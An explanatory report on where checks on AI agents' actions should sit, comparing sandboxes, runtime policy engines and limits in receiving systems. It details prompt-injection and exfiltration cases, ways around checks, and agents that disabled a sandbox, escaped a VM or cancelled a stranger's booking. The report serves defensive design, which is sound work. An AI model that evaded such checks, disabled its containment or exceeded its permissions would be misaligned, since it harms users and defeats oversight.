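# Where oversight of AI actions should sit: system boundaries, runtime checks or controls in the receiving system

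## What are the three places where an AI system's actions can be overseen?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes the task. Companies use agents to write and run code, manage cloud servers, answer customers and move money, so a wrong choice by the model can delete a database or pay the wrong person. Overseeing an agent's actions means adding a check that blocks the wrong ones or at least raises an alarm. The check can sit at the boundary around the whole system, inside the agent's loop, or in the outside system that carries out the action. Designers of shared computers faced much the same choice in the early 1970s, and their tests for a good check also apply to agents, with a couple of additions.

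### One turn of the loop

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around it, turns some of that text into action. Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, an account of a Microsoft agent that looks after cloud services, writes that the harness drives the loop, enforces policy, registers the tools and fetches the credentials.

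Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer writes that a parcel never came. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it names the refund tool and gives the order number and the amount, $900. The harness finds the program behind the refund tool, attaches the shop's credential and sends the request over the network. The payment service is the receiving system, where the action takes effect. It accepts the credential, moves the money and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the conversation, and the model takes its next turn.

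The shop might have a rule like the one Gourab Basu of the software vendor meshIQ describes in Help Net Security's interview *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, where small refunds go through automatically and anything above $100 waits for a person. The $900 refund breaks that rule. If the rule exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, nothing between the model and the payment enforces it. The model may well comply, but Microsoft points out that those instructions share a single stream of text with customers' messages, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's words.

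### Where the checks go

A boundary control limits what the whole system can reach, regardless of the purpose of any particular action. The shop might run its agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with an egress allowlist, the list of outside network destinations the agent may contact. The agent can't issue any refunds unless the payment service is on that list, so the $900 request passes just as a $40 request would.

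Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar weakness, which an outside party had disclosed to the company. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter checked the destination and allowed the upload because the product cannot work without access to that address. Anthropic concluded that putting an address on an allowlist is better understood as granting access to every function available there.

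A runtime check happens in the loop, after the model proposes a tool call and before the harness executes it. The tool's name and arguments are available at that point, so the check can compare 900 with 100 and hold the call until a person confirms. One program can make the decision and another can enforce it, as long as the loop waits for the decision. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is an open standard with eight interception points between an agent's startup and its shutdown. When a policy returns a verdict of "deny", the host program must do the blocking. If the host ignored the verdict, the call would still run and the money would be gone. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the software that runs the loop sends every planned tool call, with its context, to a separate security service before the tool runs.

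An embedded control is a check built into the receiving system. The payment service could attach a $100 limit to the agent's account and refuse anything larger that arrives without a manager's approval. That would also stop the $900 refund, whichever program sent the request. The idea dates back to at least 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, described "protected subsystems", which are bundles of programs and data. Only the bundle's own programs can access its data, and outsiders can only call a few fixed entry points. An owner could program any rule into such a bundle. One example is a file that changes only if two users agree, which is close to what the shop wants for large refunds.

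In this report, an embedded control is always a check in the receiving system, but "embedded" can also describe controls built into the agent itself. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* uses "embedded governance" for guardrails that come with the tools for building agents, so that the resulting agents are "essentially self-governing". Mavračić's opinion piece *Governing AI that actually listens* similarly argues for executable rules that travel with the deployed agent and take effect inside it when it makes a decision. A rule inside the agent may fail when the agent goes wrong, while the payment service's limit works the same way whatever state the agent is in.

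### Placement is one choice and timing is another

Discussions of agent oversight often confuse where a check sits with when it acts. As the refund example shows, oversight in each place can act early or late. Basu confuses the two a little when he argues for checks inside the agent's flow because they act while someone can still stop the refund. Runtime checks do, but so does a limit in the payment service. Much of the oversight inside the flow also comes too late, such as monitoring, which means reading an agent's actions or reasoning to raise an alert and doesn't itself stop any action.

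| Placement | Before the refund executes | While the agent is still running | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary around the system | Refuse connections to destinations off the allowlist | Cut the sandbox off from the network | Search the log of connections |
| The agent's loop | Hold the $900 call for a person (runtime check) | Raise an alert and stop the run (monitoring) | Read the transcript the next morning (monitoring) |
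| Receiving system | Refuse a refund above the limit | Suspend the agent's account after several odd refunds | Reconcile the accounts and claw the money back |

Checks made before an action takes effect can happen at different moments. According to Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, some vendors evaluate the agent's whole plan before it acts. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor at the system boundary that holds the agent's outgoing effects in a staging area while the agent keeps working, and checks them only when they are about to become real. The argument for waiting is that, if violations are rare, checking at the last moment adds less overhead than blocking at each proposal. Waiting also requires an extra mechanism to tell the agent when the monitor refuses an effect, because otherwise the agent would continue as if, for example,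 a refund had gone through.

The value of a late check depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The shop can probably recover a mistaken refund that it finds the same evening, but not a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed late checks under the name "compromise recording", the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes stand in for preventing it. Their example is a tactical plan. If the owner learns that an enemy has read it, he can draw up another, which makes the stolen one worthless. They wrote that computer systems rarely relied on the idea because a clever attacker can remove the traces of a breach, including those in the records, so nobody can guarantee its discovery.

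### The reference monitor

The standard account of what makes a check trustworthy comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force on computers whose users did not all have clearance for everything stored on them. Defences at the time put a barrier around the system and its users and assumed that everybody inside it had clearance. Anderson's panel was worried about a malicious user whom the barrier would not stop, because he already had legitimate access and could write and run his own programs. The panel concluded that the defence must sit in whatever controls the execution of programs, and must limit each program to the data and other programs that its user is authorised to use.

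An agent is in a similar position to that user. It works inside the barrier, can use valid credentials, and often writes its own programs. It can also do harm without malice. Mehta remarks that a command the model hallucinated and one an attacker injected are the same at the point where commands run.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to any data, device or other program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in each cell. The mechanism has to meet three requirements. It must be tamperproof, because it can't restrict a user who is able to change it. It must always be invoked, because any programs allowed to bypass it become part of the security mechanism and have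 to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

The report applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to test completely. It was also not tamperproof, since several teams had broken into it.

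Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement the name still used for it, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority behind it may have changed. Both conclusions matter for agents. For example, a harness relies on an earlier decision in this way if it applies a manager's approval of one refund to the next refund without checking again.

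They also recommended that a system refuse by default and list what it permits, rather than list what it refuses. An error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and goes unnoticed in normal use. Under a related rule for agents, a check should fail closed, meaning that it blocks the action if it breaks or cannot decide. Microsoft's specification requires this by treating a runtime error as "deny".

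### Four questions for any placement

For agents, applying these principles means asking whether a check covers every action, whether the agent can alter it, whether it has enough information to assess each action, and whether it acts in time.

Seeing every action is hard because one tool call can contain many actions. A call that runs a script is a single event to the harness, whatever the script does. *Kairos* argues for monitoring at the boundary because a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tools has access only to the actions that the agent declares, while one on the system's input and output covers every channel. *Tether* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal, similarly criticizes earlier reference monitors for agents for assuming structured calls with known meanings. Suppose the shop's agent also has a tool for running commands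 and can access the payment credential. It could then contact the payment service directly without triggering a runtime check attached to the refund tool, but the limit in the payment service would still apply.

Whether the agent can alter a check depends largely on whose machine the check runs on. Microsoft's first design for its cloud agent put the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code that the model wrote on one machine. Mehta objects that this layout lets the agent inspect, modify, shut down or bypass a program that inspects its commands. The guarantees of *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, depend on the assumption that the monitor and the path from it to the tool are protected from modification. A check on a payment company's servers is well out of the shop agent's reach, unless the agent's credential also allows it to change the limit.

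Anderson's requirement that the check be small is what allows confidence in those two answers, and current designs differ sharply in whether they meet it. *Agenra* uses a compact core whose functions carry machine-checked proofs, though it still depends on the compiler being correct. A second large AI model used as a check cannot meet the requirement. It may still be useful, but people have to measure its reliability because they cannot prove it.

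The 1972 scheme is hardest to apply to agents because the monitor may lack the information it needs. A cell in Anderson's matrix can record that the agent may issue refunds, but it has no natural place for a limit such as "up to $100", let alone a condition such as "if the parcel really is lost". *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. It adds that if an attacker has corrupted the directory in which the monitor looks up an address, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and approve the wrong address. In Microsoft's example, a credential for a workplace chat service is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control can check whether the credential may call the service, but it has no record of what the agent read beforehand.

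Sequences of actions cause trouble for the same reason. Forrester describes an agent that has to pay $5,000 at a company with a cap of $1,000 per transaction. The agent makes five transfers of $1,000, and each one passes. The shop's agent could likewise issue nine refunds of $100. A runtime check on the amount of each refund would allow all nine, and so would a per-transaction limit in the payment service. A running total for the order would stop them, as would a rule that each invoice can have only one payment, which is roughly the remedy Forrester reports from vendors of process software. The payment service may be better placed to keep the total, since it can also count refunds issued by other agents and by staff.

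In other respects, the receiving system has less information. After the Cowork disclosure, Anthropic put its fix on the agent's side because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Basu goes further and says that governance in the receiving system alone is not enough for agents that choose their own next step. He works for a vendor, but the Cowork case supports him on this point.

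Timing was not a separate question in Anderson's scheme, because a reference monitor validates each reference as the program makes it. Much of what companies now call oversight does not check actions as they happen. Anthropic acknowledges that the isolation around Cowork also shut out the security software that businesses run on their employees' computers. Its mitigation lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic says is not live monitoring.

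### Two ways to be wrong

Any check that requires judgment will make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. A check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so neither rate means much without the other.

In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 50 attacks in which a detail of a tool call, such as the recipient, came from a trusted source but the user had never authorised it. A check that looked only at where each detail came from missed all 50. A second check, modelled on an earlier defence called CaMeL, blocked all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks, a false alarm rate of 32%. That rate is per task, and the rate per action could be much lower, because one rejected call is enough to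 fail a task with ten. Their own system, which compares the sensitive details with a record of what the user asked for, also let none of the 50 attacks through.

These are small numbers. A check that misses 5% of attacks would still block 50 out of 50 about one time in thirteen. In a further test with a live model, Ameur and colleagues ran 110 attacks, but the model proposed only 17 corrupted calls, and the system blocked all 17. The result is 17 out of 17, not 110 out of 110, because the other attacks never reached the check.

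The rarer the harm, the more good requests a check with a given false alarm rate blocks for each bad one it stops. Suppose one refund request in a thousand is wrong, and the shop installs a check with the second set of figures, no misses and 32% false alarms. Out of a thousand requests, the check stops the bad one and about 320 good ones.

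## What can a boundary around the system stop, and what passes through it?

A boundary control fixes in advance which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. It doesn't screen individual requests, so anything inside those limits goes ahead. Its value depends on how closely the limits fit the agent's job and on who can lift them.

### The parts of a boundary

The lightest kind of boundary is a process sandbox, in which the operating system restricts a program while it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a developer's own computer and can use a sandbox to run its shell commands (typed instructions that start programs). According to Anthropic's documentation, the limits also cover every process that a command starts, and they hold even if the command "does more than its name suggests". If a script labelled as a test tries to overwrite files elsewhere on the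 disk, the operating system blocks it, even if no one has read the script.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, but it normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A flaw in that kernel can let the program out. gVisor addresses this by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. A virtual machine goes further and simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. To get out, a program generally needs a flaw in one of the simulated devices or in the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation.

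An agent in a sealed box can't do much with a user's documents, so the designer mounts selected folders, which makes them appear inside the box. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. Anthropic's engineers warn that a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can sit in an approved folder and lead outside it. The software therefore has to follow the link before it checks the path.

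An egress allowlist usually relies on a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy that runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the host name of each connection against a list of approved hosts, which starts empty. Tools that ignore the proxy, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to an approved host.

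File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced the sandbox, explains that without network limits a hijacked agent could send out the keys that log the user in to other machines, and that without file limits it could tamper with the system until it had network access. The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings files, even in folders where the agent may otherwise write, because a command that could edit those files could grant itself more permissions.

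Designers can also keep the user's credentials out of the sandbox. Cowork leaves them in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited session token, which can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's login. Another method is to put a dummy value in the sandbox. The programmer Simon Willison describes a hosted product, Deno Sandbox, in which a proxy replaces the dummy with the real key in requests to an approved host. Code in the sandbox never holds the real key, so it can't steal it, but it can still send requests that use it. If the refund agent from the online shop worked this way, an attacker couldn't extract the payment key, but the proxy would still attach the real key to a mistaken request for a $900 refund.

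### Why advocates prefer limits to judgement

Anthropic's account of May 2026 splits the risk of an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage, or blast radius, keeps growing as people give agents more access. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

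The argument for boundaries is that a hard limit holds whether an action results from a careless or malicious user, a model finding an unexpected route to its goal, or instructions an attacker planted in a file. For example, a credential that never entered the sandbox can't leak from it. Defences that work on the model only change what it tends to do, so an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times.

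Prompt injections are attacks in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Willison (2025), who coined the term, argued in *Living dangerously with Claude* that using more AI to detect these attacks is no defence because it can't be completely reliable. He advised assuming that anyone who gets text into the model controls what the agent does next. Data theft then requires a combination of private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. A network limit removes the third. He considered file access the easy part of sandboxing and network access the hard part.

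Willison found support for this view in an attack on Snowflake's data-analysis agent. The agent treated certain commands as safe to run without approval, and the attackers hid a download inside one of them. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw, but Willison distrusts any list of safe-looking commands. He prefers to assume that a command may do anything its process has permission to do, and to restrict the process. After Anthropic introduced auto mode, which uses an AI classifier to approve commands, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he still wanted deterministic limits on files and network connections by default.

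Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director there, attributes prompt injection to how language models work. A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. To estimate the possible damage, he suggests imagining that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

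The argument is strong, but "deterministic" only means that the same request gets the same answer. So a boundary with a hole lets through every attack that uses the hole, while a classifier that lets through 5% of attacks still stops most of them.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic built a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after the session. The user's computer isn't at risk, so before launch Anthropic worked mostly on protecting its own systems and isolating customers from one another. The tradeoff is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's own files.

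Claude Code needs those files. At launch, it could read freely but needed approval to write, run commands or use the network. Most of its users are developers, who can be expected to understand a command before approving it. Cowork is for office workers in general. Anthropic decided it couldn't ask them to evaluate shell commands, so it put Cowork in a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder.

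| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Container on Anthropic's servers | Developer's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Blast radius | The temporary container | The working folder | The mounted folder |
| Cost of isolation | Starting a container | Very little delay | Booting a virtual machine |
| Reliance on the user | None | Must understand shell commands | None for judging commands |

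The blast radii in this table are Anthropic's own. For Claude Code, the working folder is a fair measure of what the agent could destroy, but not of what it could leak. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to that folder and a few others, but they can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file and web tools, and any local tool servers the user has connected, run outside it under separate permission rules. The sandbox is off unless the user or an administrator turns it on, and Anthropic warns that it is "not a complete isolation boundary".

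Anthropic introduced the sandbox because users had begun to approve permission prompts without much attention. Commands inside it can run without asking, and in the company's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%. This is good evidence that the boundary reduces interruptions, but Anthropic published no comparison of harmful actions before and after. Most of the commands that would have triggered the missing prompts presumably still ran, without anyone reviewing them. That is an improvement if the sandbox's limits are tight and developers look harder at the prompts that remain.

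### Who can open the boundary

In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Because some legitimate commands fail inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run a failed command again without it. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow this. In the most permissive mode, the command runs without further approval. If the user has set a rule that always allows the command, that rule also approves the second attempt.

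The option to run commands outside the sandbox weakens the argument that a boundary doesn't depend on judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get the outer process to run something without the sandbox. The operating system enforces the limits on every command run inside the sandbox, but an attacker only has to get one command outside it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, cites a case in which the sandbox blocked Claude Code, which then disabled it to finish its task. CoSAI concludes that something independent of the agent must enforce the isolation.

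Administrators can turn off these second attempts, but by default Claude Code still runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. To make it fail closed, they also need to change another setting so that the program exits instead.

Stricter settings bring back a version of the false alarm problem, since the boundary blocks harmless work that needs something outside it. For example, Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work in the sandbox. Users can exempt it, but an exempt command runs with the user's full file and network access. Anthropic points out that if an exempt command runs a script from the working folder, the agent could edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. It recommends opening one extra folder or network address instead of exempting a command, where that would be enough.

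A boundary can also take effect too late. In three of the flaws that outside researchers reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project that contained a settings file from an attacker. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran a command in it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that checks must cover startup as well as normal running. Anthropic's fix extended the check to startup by delaying the project's settings until after the trust question.

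In Cowork's first design, no process outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions. The whole agent loop ran inside this simulated computer as an ordinary user. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the local tool servers, which connect the agent to other programs, partly because some of them had to run on the user's computer anyway.

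Anthropic says the first of these moves had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but moving the tool servers is a larger change. They now run outside Cowork's boundary, like any other software the user has installed, so the agent can trigger actions through them that the boundary doesn't contain. Administrators have to decide which servers to permit.

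### The phishing exercise

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested what happens when a dangerous instruction comes from the agent's own user. In a controlled exercise, the researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup, but one step told Claude Code to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and Claude Code sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

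The model's defences checked for actions that departed from what the user wanted, but the user had typed this request, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same with such a script. It concludes that the only defences that hold in this situation are limits in the environment, with a network limit that blocks the transfer regardless of intent and a file limit that keeps the credentials out of reach.

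The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably one prompt worked after one employee had fallen for it, not how often phishing would succeed in general. The exercise does show that a defence based on the user's intent fails when an attacker has fooled the user. Anthropic's "only" is slightly stronger than the exercise supports, because a fixed rule in the agent's loop against opening credential files, whoever asks, wouldn't depend on intent either. Such a rule would, however, have to recognise every way of opening them.

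The environment would also have to be stricter than Claude Code's current defaults. With the sandbox on, a command can still read credential files unless someone has listed them as off limits. When a command tries to reach a new address in manual mode, Claude Code asks the user, and in this exercise the attacker had already persuaded the user. A strict allowlist, which refuses unlisted addresses without asking, would have blocked the transfer, but the user or an administrator has to turn it on separately.

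### What leaves by an approved route

Even a strict allowlist can let data out through an address it approves. The Cowork leak went through the approved address of Anthropic's own service. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported it on 14 January and credited the security firm PromptArmor. The planted file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own account, and a filter that checked only the address had no basis for blocking the transfer.

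Anthropic's fix checks the account as well as the address. A new proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Because this check has to happen on the user's side, the proxy runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent's code. Anthropic says two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive even if the agent took full control of the virtual machine, because they are enforced from outside it. The new proxy presumably isn't one of the two, since it runs inside.

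Any service that does more than one thing has the same weakness. An agent may need GitHub, the code-hosting site, to download a library, but anyone can open an account there and receive data. Anthropic's documentation gives GitHub as an example of how allowing a broad domain can create a path for leaks. By default, the proxy also takes the host name from the requesting program and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so code inside the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is connecting. CoSAI treats every permitted channel as a possible leak, including the connection to the AI model itself.

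Designers can narrow what an agent may do at an approved destination by having the proxy inspect the traffic. In the web version of Claude Code, all traffic for Git, the system that tracks changes to code, goes through a proxy that checks which repository and branch the agent is writing to before it attaches the real credential. The agent can push its work to the assigned branch but nowhere else. This is much tighter than approving GitHub as a whole, but someone has to write and maintain such a filter for each service. The filter is also custom software, and Anthropic found that across its products the standard components held up while the parts it had built itself had flaws.

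That good record for standard components comes from ordinary products and may not hold against a more capable attacker. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, cites a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and agrees that such a machine won't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's own evaluation environment had also failed to contain its agents that July. The claim that a boundary works whatever the cause of an action assumes that the agent can't break the boundary. That is probably safe to assume for a refund agent if its operators keep the software up to date, but not for a model built to find security flaws.

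Agents behind separate boundaries may still influence one another through a shared channel. In a passage that Willison quoted on 1 October 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages. The instructions changed what the receiving agents did. No agent had to escape, because each sandbox permitted access to the store. Green worries that email, chat and shared documents could connect people's independently deployed personal agents in the same way. Anthropic encountered a smaller version of this risk after its phishing exercise, when staff posted the working prompt in an internal chat to discuss it and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat.

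### What isolation hides

Running an agent in a virtual machine protects the user's computer best, but it also makes the agent hardest for the user's employer to monitor. Many companies run endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. This software sees Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't see what happens inside it, and the event logs that Anthropic provides are available only afterwards. A process sandbox should hide less because it runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the computer.

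The boundary can supply some of the missing information itself. CoSAI recommends sending an alert whenever the boundary blocks a connection or the agent tries to change the sandbox's settings, and storing the records where the agent can't edit them. If a refund agent tries to contact an unknown server, the attempt is worth investigating even though it failed. But the Cowork leak wouldn't have triggered such an alert, because the boundary blocked nothing. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned document steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

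### The bad refund

For the online shop, a boundary is still worth having. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, gives an invented example of a similar business whose agent sorts customer-support tickets. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. Because the company has put only weak barriers between its systems, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. With proper separation, the support agent would have had no route to the payment service, and the damage would have been limited to customer support.

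The refund agent does need that route, so the boundary offers no further protection there. In a similar real case from August 2026, an Australian user's agent, running on Claude, cancelled a stranger's gym class reservation without being asked, to help its user get a place. The gym's booking service failed to check whose reservation the agent was cancelling. CoSAI notes that no isolation would have prevented this, because the agent used access it legitimately had. Its permission specified which service it could call but not whose bookings it could change.

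The shop's boundary likewise can't tell a refund for a lost parcel from one for a parcel that arrived. The shop could have its proxy decrypt each request and read the amount, but someone would then have to write a refund rule that sets which amounts are acceptable, and the proxy would enforce that rule at the boundary.

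## How do fixed rules check an action before it runs?

The online shop's refund rule depends on which tool the agent tries to use and how much money it tries to send. A policy engine is a program that compares structured facts like these with rules people wrote beforehand and returns a decision. The comparison doesn't involve an AI model, so the same facts always get the same decision.

General-purpose policy engines are mature products, but Microsoft points out that they have no model of an agent's loop, so each team has to work out when to consult the engine, which facts to collect and how to carry out its decision. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), released in June 2026, standardises that work and leaves the rules in existing policy languages such as Rego and Cedar.

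### The refund rule in a policy engine

The harness, which Microsoft calls the host, can call the engine at eight points. At startup, a policy can check the agent's configuration. During the run, policies can check the customer's message, the full text before it goes to the model, the model's reply, a tool call before it runs, the tool's result before it enters the conversation, and the final answer before the customer gets it. The eighth point, at shutdown, is for logging and audit.

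The refund rule belongs just before the tool call. When the model proposes the $900 refund, the host holds the call and submits a snapshot, which is a record of whatever the rules may need, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and any approvals. ACS puts this into a standard form, with the order number and the amount as the target of the check. It can also attach evidence from other services, including AI classifiers. In plain words, the shop's policy might be:

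```
refund, amount missing or not above zero           -> deny
refund, amount up to $100                          -> allow
refund, approval on record for this order
        and this amount                            -> allow
any other refund                                   -> escalate
```

The engine applies the first line that matches. The second line allows a $40 refund, while the $900 refund matches only the last line. "Escalate" means the host must send the refund to a person, or block it if there is no approval system. If a manager agrees, the host can resubmit the call with the approval in the snapshot. The third line includes the order and the amount so that approval for one refund can't be used for another.

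The remaining verdict in the original design is "warn", which lets the action proceed but records a warning. The version in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a package of controls for agents, adds "transform", which gives the host an altered copy of the data to use instead, for example with a card number removed.

Because the engine keeps no memory, an auditor can rerun a decision from the same policy and snapshot. The shop would have to store the snapshots itself, since the engine's logs leave out tool arguments by default. If a classifier supplied evidence, the auditor would also need its original output, because the classifier might produce a different result the second time.

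The alternative to checking a rule in code is to put it in the agent's instructions. In an internal test that Microsoft published in April 2026, agents with only written safety instructions broke policy on 12 of 45 adversarial prompts (26.67%). A sample of this size is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 41%, and even 16% is too high for a payment rule. Checking typical rules in code added less than a millisecond per call in Microsoft's measurements, so speed is no reason to leave the rule in the prompt.

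### What goes into the snapshot

Microsoft argues for a check in the loop mainly because it can take account of what the agent has already read, as in the earlier example of the chat credential and the confidential document. In ACS, the host labels the document confidential and keeps that label in later snapshots, while the policy file lists each tool's clearance. A rule can then block the agent from posting to a chat channel whose clearance is too low for the document.

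All of this depends on the information the host supplies. If the host loses the label, the engine approves the post and its log records a correct decision. Similarly, a rule could add up the nine refunds of $100, but only if the host lists the earlier refunds in each snapshot. If the customer opens a new conversation for each request, the host also has to fetch that history from outside the conversation.

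A rule's reliability also depends on where its facts come from. Suppose the shop adds a condition that the parcel must be lost. The host can get the parcel's status from the delivery company's system. If it uses the model's summary of the conversation instead, the rule relies on the customer's story, and a persuasive customer can satisfy it even if the parcel isn't lost.

The engine also cannot control actions that bypass the points where the host calls it, such as a refund sent by a script. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) distinguish between voluntary compliance, where the agent can skip the check, and enforced compliance, where every action has to pass through it. They admit that an agent able to run code may be able to skip even an enforced check. They propose limiting code execution or confining it to a sandbox, so a check in the loop also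 needs a system boundary to cover every action.

### When two permitted actions add up to a harmful one

An agent at the shop is allowed to look up customer records and send emails, and both actions are routine. If it reads a thousand records and then emails a stranger, it may have leaked the customer database, although each call was within its permissions. A rule that examines one call at a time can't distinguish this email from an ordinary one. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its toolkit checked calls individually and did not yet connect them into sequences.

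Kaptein and colleagues set out a general form for rules that do take the sequence into account. Each rule *j* is a function

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *Pᵢ*, *s\**, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity, *Pᵢ* is its path so far (the steps it has completed, with their inputs and outputs), *s\** is the action it proposes, and Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which other agents have read which data. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1.

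One example rule deals with leaks. The engine records the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the rule divides that level by the maximum on the scale. If the agent has read customer records at level 3 out of 4, an email to a stranger scores 0.75. If it has read nothing sensitive, the same email scores 0. The company decides which scores let the action pass, which pause the agent (perhaps for a person's approval) and which end the task. Most rules need only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, so the engine doesn't have to reread the whole path every time.

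The organisational state matters when no single agent's path contains the violation. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides separate. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both act within their permissions, but restricted information may have reached the trading side. A rule can catch this only if the engine keeps a shared record across both agents, which may be slightly out of date in a busy system.

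To combine the rules into one score, they use

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

which they describe as the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. That is correct only if the violations are independent, and several rules may well react to the same confidential file. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, enough to block an action that none of them would have blocked alone. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this effect themselves.

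The rules' individual scores aren't real probabilities yet either. To check that a score of 0.75 means a violation three times out of four, a company would need a large set of recorded runs labelled by people, and according to the paper, such data doesn't exist at the necessary scale. The paper has no experiments, and all three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine. The paper's case for considering the path is convincing without the probabilities, since most of its example rules return only 0 or 1. For example, the shop could block any email to a new address after the agent has read more than one customer's record.

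### What watching and halting can enforce

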